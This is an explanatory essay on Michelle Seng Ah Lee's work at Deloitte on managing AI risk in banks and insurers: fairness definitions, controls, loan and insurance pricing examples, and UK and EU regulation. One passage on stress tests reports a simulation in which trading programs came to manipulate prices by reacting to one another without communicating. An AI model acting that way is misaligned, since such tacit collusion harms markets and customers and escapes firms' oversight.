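# Michelle Seng Ah Lee's work on AI risk management and algorithm auditing at Deloitte

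## Lee's role at Deloitte and the basics of AI risk management

Michelle Seng Ah Lee is a computer scientist and risk adviser. Lee worked on artificial intelligence at Deloitte UK, the British arm of the accounting and consulting firm, while studying algorithmic fairness at Oxford and then Cambridge. Researchers in that field study how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to measure and correct unequal treatment. Lee writes mostly about banks and insurers, which use machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases) to decide who gets a loan and what an insurance policy costs.

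Lee's central proposal is that a firm should treat the harms its AI systems can do, discrimination above all, as risks, and manage them through the procedures it already has for risks such as fraud or bad debts. These procedures are part of the firm's risk management framework, the policies, roles and procedures it uses to identify, assess, control and monitor its risks. Lee, Floridi and Denev (2020) argued in *Innovating with Confidence* that a financial firm can adopt AI without overhauling its framework, but must understand how AI makes risks harder to detect. Luciano Floridi is a philosopher who supervised Lee at Oxford, and Alexander Denev was a colleague at Deloitte. The title came from the subtitle of Deloitte's *AI and risk management*, a 2018 paper with eight authors, including Lee. Because Lee developed the proposal with others, including at Deloitte, her own contribution is hard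 to separate out.

### From consulting to a Cambridge doctorate

The fullest account of Lee's career at the firm is Deloitte's *Women in Risk Advisory*, a promotional profile. It has no date, but Deloitte must have written it before September 2022, because Lee was still hoping to submit a doctoral thesis that month. Lee joined Deloitte in 2014, straight from a bachelor's degree at Stanford, as a strategy and operations consultant. In 2015 she decided to move to London, and a partner recommended her to the AI and data science team there, which happened to sit within risk analytics. (Lee herself put the move in 2016 in an undated interview, DataKind UK's *Committee member Michelle Lee*.)

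Lee's change of direction came partly through DataKind, a charity that lends volunteer data scientists to other charities. She told the interviewer that consulting had not always let her work with data and complex algorithms, so in 2014 she joined a DataKind project in New York that analyzed criminal justice records to identify the characteristics of repeat offenders. She said it had helped her data science career more than anything else.

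In 2018 Lee went part-time at Deloitte to take a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, and in 2019 she began a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge under Jatinder Singh and Jon Crowcroft. By the time of the profile, she was working one day a week for Deloitte and six on her doctorate. Cambridge's record of her thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, is dated 30 September 2022.

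Lee's current employer is uncertain. The latest biography to name a post is The AI Summit London's *Michelle Lee*, which survives in a copy from April 2024. It describes her as a "Senior Manager and AI lead in Risk Advisory" at a "Big 4" firm, meaning Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. The firm is almost certainly Deloitte, because Lee described her job in similar terms while she worked there. The biography may have been written earlier, in 2023, because it lists nine years of volunteering since 2014.

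In 2025 Deloitte introduced a conference speaker as its Trustworthy AI lead in the UK (*Lewis Keating*), a job close to the one Lee had held. Lee may have left or moved to other work, or the firm may have had two senior people in the area. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, an April 2026 paper by Lee, Padh and colleagues, lists only a Cambridge affiliation for Lee, while the 2020 article listed both Oxford and Deloitte. Lee was at Deloitte until at least 2022 and probably until 2023 or early 2024, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether she stayed after that.

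### The basic terms, in one loan model

Risk managers' terms are easiest to understand through a bank's loan model, and Lee often returns to lending. A bank might train a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay, then approve those who score above a cut-off.

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as sex or race, which are called protected attributes. The bank leaves sex out of the data, but the model can still get much of the same information from each applicant's occupation, since some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female. Occupation is then a proxy for sex. If women get fewer loans than their repayment records justify, and nobody at the bank intended this, the model has an unintended bias.

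Suppose the bank compares men and women with similar finances and finds that the model approves 60% of the men and 52% of the women. A control is any rule, test or procedure that reduces a risk. This comparison becomes a control once the bank runs it before every release and blocks models that fail. To define failure, the bank needs a risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. If it sets the limit at a gap of three percentage points and the data scientists rework the model to reduce the gap to two, the residual risk is those two points plus whatever the test cannot detect, such as unfairness to a group the bank never thought to compare.

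The vocabulary comes from areas where a firm can choose its own limit. For example, a bank may decide to lose more money on bad loans in order to lend more. But it cannot choose how much unlawful discrimination to accept, so it can set an appetite for unfairness only within the law, and the two-point gap might still be illegal.

Banks divide this work among three lines of defence. The first line is the lending managers and data scientists who build and run the model. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set the limits and challenge the first line's tests. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two did their jobs.

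An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system and its surrounding process against stated criteria. An adviser helps the bank choose its fairness test and design its controls, while an auditor examines and reports on the result and should not have designed it. Deloitte's algorithm assurance practice (assurance means checking something and giving an opinion on it) is in a different part of the business from Lee's. Its leader, according to The AI Summit London's *Mark Cankett*, is a partner in the Audit & Assurance group, whereas Lee's known posts from 2015 onwards were in risk analytics and risk advisory. Lee has written a good deal about how to audit algorithms, but the public record shows her working as an adviser and researcher and includes no audit that she carried out for a client.

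### What Lee built

Lee's early projects at Deloitte were mostly ordinary applied data science. Deloitte lists a neural network that picked promising sites for a cash machine operator, a scheduling tool for a hospital, and EMILIE, a chatbot for risk teams, which offices across the firm's North-South Europe region came to use. Lee's team reused the idea behind the cash machine work in a pro bono project for the youth homelessness charity Depaul UK. They combined government data with the charity's records and scored each local authority on whether the charity could usefully expand there.

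Lee's later work was about the risks of such systems. In 2018 she was building the first version of Deloitte's fairness toolkit, and she went on to lead a set of products that the firm sells as Trustworthy AI, including tools for fairness, explainability and robustness. Deloitte has published little about how its tools work, but in general a fairness tool compares a model's results across groups, an explainability tool estimates which inputs drove a decision, and a robustness tool tests whether the model still performs when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. For the loan model, a fairness tool would find the gap between men and women, an explainability tool might trace it to occupation, and a robustness tool would test whether the model still worked in a recession.

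Lee also led the development of Deloitte's AI governance framework and controls library. A controls library is a catalogue in which a typical entry names a risk, the control that reduces it, who is responsible and what evidence shows that they did the work. For the loan model, one entry might require comparing approval rates before launch, another might require repeating the comparison every quarter, and a third might require a lawyer to approve any new type of data.

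According to Deloitte, the library helps clients speed up their gap analysis as they move AI systems from trial into regular use. In a gap analysis, an adviser compares the client's controls with those in the library and lists the missing ones. A bank might find that it tests every new model for fairness but doesn't repeat the test after launch. It then decides whether to add the control or accept the risk. A gap analysis can also cover people's skills. Lee and colleagues noted that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, had suggested that compliance staff might start with a gap analysis of their own ability to supervise algorithmic trading.

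A gap analysis is quick and repeatable, which is presumably why firms pay for it. But it cannot find a control that is missing from both the library and the client, and a tick against a control shows that the control exists, not that it works.

### Practice and research

While building the fairness toolkit, Lee noticed, as she later told Deloitte, that much academic work on fairness "did not align with real-life applications". This was a practitioner's impression rather than the result of a study, but it led her to return to university and research the problem. In *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions*, which she wrote alone, Lee (2019) objected to academics treating their definitions of fairness as universal, and used credit risk to show that each definition carries ethical values and fits only certain settings. She and Singh later examined the gaps in open-source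 fairness toolkits and wrote a questionnaire for finding unintended bias. In her thesis abstract, Lee names the gap between academic theory and practical use as a key reason there is so little consensus on how to define, test for or reduce unfair bias.

"I run round-table discussions with clients about new risks they are facing," Lee told the University of Cambridge in March 2021. She explained that these discussions also fed into her research, which in turn shaped the approaches and toolkits she proposed to clients. She told Deloitte that everything she published was founded in practical challenges she had seen clients face. This is a strength in a field where many papers test their methods on the same few public datasets. But the discussions were with firms that use the algorithms, and people who had been refused a loan by a bank would probably have raised different problems.

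In the same March 2021 article, which reported a talk to Black sixth-form students from London, Lee complained of "poor AI management" and gave two examples: a credit card company that a regulator investigated over claims that its algorithms gave men higher credit limits than women, and a Californian pilot of crime-prediction software that turned out to track where minorities lived. She also argued that homogeneous teams build technology that works best for people like themselves, a point she repeated in Deloitte's *Michelle Seng Ah Lee*. She told the students that the difficult question is which unequal outcomes are ethically acceptable.

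Lee discussed who should answer that question in another interview from the doctoral years, University of Cambridge's *Understanding 'fairness' in machine learning algorithms*. Lee wanted a data scientist who builds an insurance pricing model to be able to explain the options to senior executives, who would then choose. The data scientist might say that one version lowers the risk of the whole portfolio and makes cover cheaper on average but affects particular groups, and explain how the firm would address those effects. This is a risk manager's approach, since the decision is made by people whom the firm and its regulators can hold responsible. It also leaves a moral judgement to the party that profits from the outcome, subject to the law.

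Lee's work returns several times to the problem that a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. In 2020, Lee and colleagues suggested that banks keep lending experimentally to some people just below the cut-off. Lee described the problem again to DataKind UK as part of the thesis, adding that such uncertainty tends to be greater for groups that lenders and employers have historically excluded. The 2026 paper covers the problem in full. It advises lenders to experiment in proportion to their uncertainty and risk appetite, but acknowledges that choosing borderline applicants at random may breach discrimination law, because two similar people can get different answers.

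Lee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated applicants over ten quarters. One model retrained only on the loans it had granted. Three others also lent to a share of borderline applicants, chosen in different ways. A fifth counted the expected profit or loss on refused loans as well as the results of granted ones. When the simulated repayment data was biased, the fifth method narrowed the differences between groups without reducing profit, but it earned somewhat less when the data was unbiased. The other four had very similar results. The simulations therefore give more support to counting refused loans than to the original suggestion of experimental lending. They present the methods as illustrations and leave trials at real lenders to future work.

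### Who paid, and how much is public

Deloitte partly funded Lee's and Denev's work on the 2020 article, according to a disclosure on its first page. Aviva, a British insurer, funded Lee's doctorate, and the thesis record also lists the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Aviva was sponsoring three doctoral students under a partnership with Cambridge, and its chief data scientist, Orlando Machado, said the company wanted "an impartial, world-class academic view". Lee's research covered algorithmic pricing, which is central to an insurer's business, and Deloitte sells the kind of advice the 2020 article recommends. The main backers of the work therefore had a commercial interest in the conclusion that firms can manage AI's risks and keep using it, though none of this shows that a sponsor changed a finding.

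Outsiders can check Lee's academic work, and in the interview about insurance pricing Lee promised to release the doctoral code and methods as open source. The work at Deloitte is mostly not public. A Deloitte speaker biography credits Lee with building "proprietary AI solutions for risk management", and the firm's *Women in Risk Advisory* profile has one sentence about the controls library. The profile does not list the library's controls, name a bank or insurer that used it, or report whether any client's models became fairer afterwards.

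## Managing AI risk within a financial firm's existing framework

In its 2018 paper, two years before the article by Lee, Floridi and Denev, Deloitte argued that banks and insurers should extend their existing risk procedures to cover AI and fill the gaps, rather than build new ones. Deloitte reasoned that AI creates few completely new types of risk. Mostly it makes familiar risks, which firms already have procedures for, harder to spot or changes the form they take. The paper does not show which parts Lee wrote.

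The argument depends most on its first premise, which Deloitte stated as a belief and supported with examples rather than data. The examples came from its AI risk management framework, which covered over 60 risks. Deloitte published a selection of these, sorted under headings any bank would recognize, such as model, technology, conduct and supplier risk. Many entries describe an old problem in a worse form. For instance, skewed data could always distort a pricing formula, but the skew is harder to find when a model keeps learning from new data. Elsewhere in the paper, Deloitte conceded that AI may "even introduce new risks". Almost any risk would also fit under headings this broad. An insurer could classify a chatbot's invented policy terms as conduct risk, but its existing checks might still miss them.

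Extending the existing procedures to AI also takes substantial work. Deloitte wanted firms to reconsider their risk appetite for each type of risk, write new documents such as a fairness policy, and repeat their checks more often. For high-risk systems, risk staff might have to work alongside developers day to day, which Deloitte acknowledged would strain resources.

### The insurance pricing example

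Deloitte divided AI risk management into four stages (identify, assess, control and monitor) and illustrated them with a hypothetical property insurer. The insurer's model sets prices partly from unstructured data, such as text and images.

At the first stage, the insurer identifies what could go wrong. If a carnival or demonstration passes through a street, the model might treat signs of the crowd as a permanent feature of the area, and residents would keep paying higher premiums because of an event that lasted a day. This can happen because the insurer doesn't know in advance which features the model will use. Deloitte also worried that another model might reuse the photos to tag people in the crowd, link them to their social media accounts without consent, and use the result to price their motor or holiday insurance. The insurer should repeat this stage as the model learns, or if a tool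 that once advised staff starts advising customers.

To assess the risk, the insurer compares the AI model's prices with those of an older, non-AI model, which might consider only a building's physical features and immediate surroundings. If the price for a house on the carnival route is £400 under the old model and £520 under the new one, someone has to explain the difference. The comparison shows the insurer which prices to investigate, but it can't show which price is right, because the new model may account for a real hazard that the old one missed.

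The main control in the example is a test on unfamiliar data. The insurer trains the model on, say, 80% of its past pricing records and tests it on the other 20%. This catches a model that has memorized its training examples without learning anything general. But if the insurer splits the records at random, the test might well miss the misleading pattern from the carnival, because both parts cover the same period and can contain it. Deloitte also suggested testing the model on data from different periods, which would work better against a one-off event, and feeding it deliberately biased data to see whether the bias comes through in the results.

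Another control refers a case to a human underwriter when the model's confidence in its price is too low. This helps only if the model's confidence is low when its price is wrong. If the model classified a carnival as a permanent hazard with high confidence, this control would not refer the case, and the insurer would have to rely on manual review of large differences from the old prices.

Once the model is in use, the insurer monitors its results. Deloitte's simplest measure, drawn from the test data, was how often the model rejects people and whether it consistently rejects a particular group. Consistent rejection could indicate bias or a difference in risk, and telling the two apart requires a definition of fairness. Because an insurer can also drive customers away through price without rejecting anyone, Deloitte added checks on whether any group is disappearing from the portfolio and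 whether profits from one group have risen sharply. Staff would also read discrimination complaints and compare people the model narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected.

The example is invented, and Deloitte reported no results from a real insurer. It still supports the conclusion fairly well for this kind of model, because most of the checks are stricter versions of ordinary model testing. But these checks rely on an older model for comparison and past cases with known outcomes, both of which the insurer in the example happens to have.

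### From design to internal audit

The 2020 article organized the same work around a product's life cycle. Lee and colleagues used unlawful discrimination as their running example and divided the work roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the firm does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decides which systems count as AI, assesses their risks and chooses controls | Technical and business owners, with risk, compliance, legal and ethics staff |
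| Build | Tests the model, documents it and obtains approval | The technical team, with an independent committee checking its work |
| Production | Confirms that the system is safe at full scale and prepares a way to stop it | The business owner increasingly takes over, with risk managers still involved |
| Monitoring | Tracks fairness and complaints, and re-validates the model | The business owner, with legal staff reporting changes in the law and internal audit setting its own reviews |

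Many of the individual controls, including the stop switch and the audit trail, were already in Deloitte's paper. The article mainly adds when someone has to act. For example, before a developer uses an open-source tool, the legal team has to check that the tool's license allows commercial use. Changing the firm's definition of fairness counts as a material change, so the relevant people must record their approval. Without such a record, a team could get a failing model approved by quietly changing the definition of fairness used to test it.

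The stop switch lets staff halt an algorithm after a critical error and return to manual work. It is only useful if the firm still employs people who can do that work. Deloitte warned in 2018 that a firm that loses too many staff after automating may be unable to perform its processes by hand. Lee and colleagues recommended training for internal auditors and wanted them to plan for AI components separately from the larger systems that contain them. Otherwise, an auditor might review a claims system every year without ever examining the model inside it.

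Lee and colleagues proposed a "gradual hand-off of accountability" from the technical owner to the business owner, whereas Deloitte had asked for one clearly identified owner of each application. A gradual hand-off could cause trouble because Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior executives personally accountable for the areas they run. If a loan model starts discriminating during the handover, each owner can blame the other. Setting a date for the handover would avoid this.

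### Rules borrowed from trading

In 2018 there was no set of financial rules for AI, so Deloitte took its principles "in large part" from algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets automatically. It cautioned that how far these principles applied outside trading would depend on how AI was used. Lee and colleagues were less careful, and introduced their rules for the build stage as principles that were meant for other technologies but "apply equally to AI".

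Some of the rules for trading algorithms carry over well to other models. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a firm to describe its trading algorithms within 14 days, and a bank that couldn't list its lending models would be as hard to supervise as a firm that couldn't describe its trading algorithms. Approval before launch, records of changes and a stop switch are sensible for any software that can repeat a mistake thousands of times.

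The analogy is weaker for unfair treatment. A faulty trading program often loses the firm's own money, so the firm soon sees the loss in its accounts and has a strong reason to stop the program. An unfair insurance price may be profitable, and customers usually can't see what others pay. Lee and colleagues suggested counting complaints and appeals about unfair credit decisions as a warning sign, but people complain only about unfairness they can detect. A lender that switches off its model also keeps applicants waiting, whereas a trading firm can often leave the market for an afternoon with little effect on anyone else.

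Discussing a regulator's draft guidance on algorithmic trading, Deloitte said that the principles' "real power resides in their specificity" to trading, and concluded that AI guidance would also have to be specific to each use. This is a good argument against borrowing too freely from trading rules, since by that standard lending and insurance pricing need rules of their own.

### General-purpose models and agents

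Both texts were written for predictive models with a defined task, such as estimating the chance of a claim. Firms now use a much wider range of systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (October 2026) summarizes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 86% of responding firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. In the 2024 survey, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) accounted for 17% of uses, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The categories and respondents differ, so the figures don't measure growth exactly, but the change is large.

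The checks in the insurance example work less well for these systems. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), an Australian framework from the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, points out that a generative model can give two different answers to the same question, and that its behavior can change when the vendor updates it. An insurer can hold back 20% of its pricing records for testing, but there is no equivalent set of known answers for everything a customer might ask a chatbot. Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also leave people less time to step in.

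The Australian framework states that AI brings new risks as well as amplifying old ones. Yet it too adds to a firm's existing risk management and is "deliberately not another stand-alone scheme". This suggests that Deloitte's conclusion can hold without its first premise. A firm may need new tests for AI and still be right to manage them through its existing committees, limits and reporting lines.

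Surveys suggest that many financial firms have not fully extended their procedures to AI. In a 2025 survey used by the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, 74% of respondents from financial firms rated their risk management as effective for AI. Yet fewer than one in three had AI-specific items on their risk register, and fewer than one in four mentioned AI in their risk appetite statement. There were only 27 respondents, mostly from larger organizations. The larger British survey found a similar gap. Among the 105 firms that completed the full version, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, as DIGIT noted. Firms seem to skip monitoring more often than any other stage, although it is the one Deloitte and Lee most wanted them to strengthen.

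Agents are so far less of a problem than their wide use might suggest. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed some agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. For the decisions Lee writes about, such as who gets a loan, firms still mostly use agents to support people.

### Responsibility for a vendor's model

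The usual view is that a firm remains responsible for the models it buys. Deloitte said in 2018 that regulated firms cannot outsource this responsibility "under any circumstance", and that vendors' models should undergo the same rigorous testing as in-house ones before deployment. Lee and colleagues argued that a bank whose chatbot runs on another company's language software must still manage the chatbot within its own framework. The FCA took the same position on AI agents in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it, and that they must be able to show that they understand its autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs.

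This rule rightly makes the firm answerable to the customer, since an insurer could otherwise escape liability for discrimination by buying its pricing model from a vendor. It is much less clear that firms can comply. Third parties supply 53% of the systems that firms in the British survey class as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using them. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey that cites the Financial Times, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on vendors' assurances.

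After talking to around 140 firms in 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for them to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October 2026 guidance, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

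A firm can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it. To check a vendor's property pricing, the insurer could submit pairs of houses that differ only in whether their street recently held a carnival, then compare the prices. It could also keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every update. But it can't inspect the training data from outside, and unless its contract says so, it can't stop the vendor from changing the model or require notice of changes. Outside testing works best when the firm can list the cases that matter, which is realistic for a house price quote, harder for a general chatbot, and harder still for an agent that chooses its own steps.

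The duty therefore makes most sense as a limit on what a firm buys. If a bank can't test a vendor's model well enough to defend its loan decisions, it shouldn't use the model for loans. The figures on vendors' assurances suggest that many firms haven't drawn that conclusion. A single bank may also struggle to negotiate better access, because the three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey.

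### Financial regulation in 2025 and 2026

British regulators mostly agree with Deloitte. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they don't plan AI-specific rules for finance and consider that existing rules on model risk, outsourcing and senior managers' accountability already cover AI. The FCA also relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the duty could discourage firms from using AI that discriminates against vulnerable customers or people with protected characteristics.

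The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to study AI in retail finance, took the same approach, leaving the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Like Deloitte and Lee's work, it concluded that checking a model at launch is not enough. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a need to extend model risk management to live monitoring, partly because models update continuously and draw on inputs the firm did not create.

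In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticized the regulators in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* for a "wait-and-see" approach that they said exposed the public to serious harm. The committee asked the FCA for detailed guidance by the end of 2026, including on how far senior managers should understand the AI they answer for. It also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

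The stress tests differ most clearly from Lee's approach, because a firm cannot use its own framework to see what happens when many firms' models react to the same signal. Deloitte listed such herding among its market risks, along with dependence on a few large vendors, but a single insurer can do little about either. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another without communicating, though each firm might have found nothing wrong with its own program.

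The FCA published its guidance on October 19 as a set of good practices and areas for improvement. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from supervision, industry engagement and trials, including AI Live Testing, which the FCA had planned to run with two groups of about five to ten firms each. The guidance covers consumer protection, governance and operational resilience, and aims to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Eight years after Deloitte asked for guidance specific to each use, firms have examples but still have to work out much of the detail themselves.

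The FCA's November statement on agents also covers customers' possible use of agents, a risk that neither Deloitte nor Lee and colleagues considered. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what it has permission to do, and whether to accept payments it instructs. Lee's product stages begin when a firm designs or adopts its own system, but a customer's agent comes from outside, so the firm has no design stage in which to assess it.

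The European Union has gone further with a law specific to AI. Its AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or price their life or health insurance, as high-risk. This covers a bank's loan model but not Deloitte's property insurance model. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and make human oversight possible. They can combine this work with risk procedures that other EU law already requires, which is close to what Lee proposes, but they can't use their own risk appetite to decide whether to do it. Providers must also tell the firms that use their systems about accuracy and known limits, so vendors bear part of the burden that British rules leave with buyers. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December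 2027.

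## Choosing and justifying a fairness test

Before a bank can block the release of unfair models, it has to decide which fairness test a model must pass. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict, so a model can pass one test and fail another. In *Innovating with Confidence*, Lee and colleagues argued that a firm should choose a definition for each use of AI, justify the choice, and then use the matching test as a control.

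### Six definitions

In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute (0 for one group, 1 for the other), Y is what actually happens (1 if the applicant repays) and Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 means approval). P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

**Fairness through unawareness** means leaving the protected attribute out of the model. Lee and colleagues objected that proxies can still reveal it.

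**Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The formula doesn't involve the recorded outcomes, Y, so a firm can use it where past discrimination has made them unreliable. But if the groups differ for a legitimate reason, requiring equal approval rates makes the predictions less accurate and can discriminate against the other group. The formula also doesn't require the firm to pick the best applicants from each group.

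**Equalized odds** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

**Equal opportunity** applies this condition only to people who would repay (y = 1). The objection to both is that they treat the recorded outcomes as correct and so miss any discrimination already in the data.

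**Individual fairness** requires similar people to get similar results. Defining "similar" is hard because the definition can't rely on anything the protected attribute has influenced. Comparing individuals also takes more computing power than comparing groups.

A decision meets **counterfactual fairness** if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group. To test this, a firm needs a causal model of how, say, sex affects occupation, income and risk. Lee and colleagues thought such models were often too hard to specify in finance.

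### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the bank's model produces these results.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Repayers approved | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Total approved | 76 | 62 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 87% |

The model satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. To equalize the approval rates by lending more to the second group, the bank would have to approve another 14 people. Only six of that group's rejected applicants would repay, so at least eight of the 14 would default. Even in that best case, the bank would approve 100% of the second group's repayers and 40% of its defaulters, which breaks equalized odds.

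A better model would have the same problem. Say t is the share of repayers a model approves and f the share of defaulters, with both the same across groups. If a share r of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is f + (t − f)r. In the example, the rate is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 for the first group and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62 for the second. The two rates can be equal only if both groups repay equally often or if t equals f, in which case the model doesn't distinguish repayers from defaulters.

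A real bank never learns whether the 62 refused applicants would have repaid, so it could check demographic parity directly but would have to estimate equalized odds.

Lee and colleagues suggested that demographic parity may suit hiring, where an employer wants a diverse workforce, but may reduce accuracy too much in pricing. They also noted that a mortgage lender may worry most about approving loans that default, while a bank predicting which customers will leave may worry more about failing to identify those who do. Lee and colleagues offered no general rule and concluded that someone still needed to work out which definitions suit which uses. The firm therefore has a duty to justify its choice but no standard for judging that justification.

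### Which variables a model may use

Lee and colleagues also wanted firms to screen each input variable before building a model by weighing its relevance to risk against its correlation with a protected attribute. Income differs between men and women, partly because more women work part-time, but it is so relevant to repayment that a lender may still use it. An applicant's email domain may also predict risk, but if it correlates strongly with race, the lender may have to drop it, because there is no good reason to think an email provider affects whether someone repays.

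Whether a variable is acceptable depends on the product, and one that is acceptable for a premium credit card might not be for a mortgage. In 2018 the FCA listed six questions for deciding whether to intervene against price discrimination. They cover how vulnerable the customers are, how badly the practice affects them, how many people it affects, how transparent the pricing is, how essential the product is and whether society would see the practice as unfair. Lee and colleagues used the questions to argue for closer scrutiny of mortgages, car insurance and current accounts than of premium credit cards, because more people depend on the first three and more of those people are vulnerable.

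American lenders screen variables in much the same way. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. A former regulator described a green list of variables with a clear link to credit, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a red list of those that models may not use.

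The screen depends on judgments about cause, which Lee and colleagues considered difficult when they discussed counterfactual fairness. It also examines variables one at a time. In a later paper, Lee and two co-authors cited the legal scholar Gillis's argument that inputs that each look relevant can still produce unequal outcomes together. A firm should therefore use the screen as a first filter and also test the finished model.

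### Car insurance after the ban on using sex

Lee and colleagues' main evidence against unawareness came from car insurance. A European court ruling barred insurers from charging men and women different prices from 21 December 2012 (Newcastle University, 2016). Lee and colleagues reported that the gap between men's and women's premiums then widened from £27 to £101 because insurers turned to variables correlated with sex, such as occupation. They also cited a study of a million quotes in which laborers and barbers faced the highest median prices, and secretaries and personal assistants the lowest.

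Both figures are real, but both date from after the ban. Insurance Age's *Average car insurance price difference between sexes just £27* reports the £27 gap for the second quarter of 2013, and Insurance Post's *Men paying more than women for car insurance despite EU gender directive* reports the £101 gap for the last quarter of 2016. The gap was £112 before the ban, according to Insurance Times' *And the gender gap gets narrower despite premium increases for males*, so it narrowed sharply at first and then widened again.

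The longer record gives their argument some support, because men still paid more after insurers removed sex from the formula. Before the ban, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) published average premiums of £728 for men and £655 for women, so men paid 11% more. Confused.com's *Women's car insurance* puts the averages for March to May 2026 at £764 and £628, so men paid 22% more.

The averages can't show whether proxies caused it. A source quoted by Insurance Times said that men generally drive more powerful cars, which have more accidents. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the credit rating agency Fitch defended occupation as a valid guide to driving habits. But the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that charging builders more could be indirect discrimination, because most builders are men. Both could be right, since occupation may predict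 accidents and also indicate a driver's sex.

*Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (City, University of London, 2023) describes a method four researchers proposed for separating the two effects. The insurer predicts risk from all characteristics, including sex, and then averages sex out of the price. Suppose male builders cost an insurer £500 a year and female builders £400, and half of all drivers are men. Every builder would then pay £450. If the insurer instead left sex out of its model, it would charge builders nearly £500, because almost all the builders in its data are men. To stop sex from influencing the price, the insurer has to use it when building the model, which is not allowed under unawareness.

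### The mortgage study

In her 2019 article, Lee argued that lenders should quantify each model's trade-offs in context instead of labelling it simply fair or unfair. Lee and Floridi tried this approach on American mortgage records from 2011 in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (2020). They randomly drew 50,000 approved and 50,000 refused applications from Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. They then trained five common types of model to predict approval without using race or sex: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), naive Bayes and nearest neighbors.

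In the sample, lenders had approved 52% of white applicants and 29% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 56% of the rate for white applicants, well below the 80% that American employment regulators use as a threshold for disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group regardless of intent. The sample exaggerates the gap because half of its applications were approved, compared with about 76% in the full data. Reweighting the sample to match the full data gives approval rates of roughly 77% for white applicants and 56% for Black applicants. The ratio is then about 73%, which is still below the threshold.

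No model did best on every standard fairness test. The random forest had larger racial gaps than logistic regression on all but one test. Lee and Floridi asked how a lender should weigh a 30-point change on one test against a 15-point change on another, when neither number measures the effect on people.

They compared the models on two outcomes instead. The first, which they called financial inclusion, was the expected value of the loans that a lender with $1 billion could make. The second was the share of Black applicants refused. The random forest did better than naive Bayes on both. It added $55.27 million in loans, equivalent to 368 loans of the median size, and lowered the refusal rate for Black applicants by 10.7 percentage points. Choosing between the decision tree and logistic regression was harder, because the tree added $15.6 million in loans but raised the refusal rate for Black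 applicants by 3.8 percentage points.

The study is also better evidence against unawareness than the car insurance case. For an otherwise typical applicant, having a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration raised the estimated probability of being Black from 19% to 36%. These loans cost more, and an earlier audit found that lenders more often encouraged minority borrowers to consider them, so the loan type is a proxy for both race and risk. Adding race to the models affected refusals less than the choice of model did.

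I would trust the dollar figures much less.

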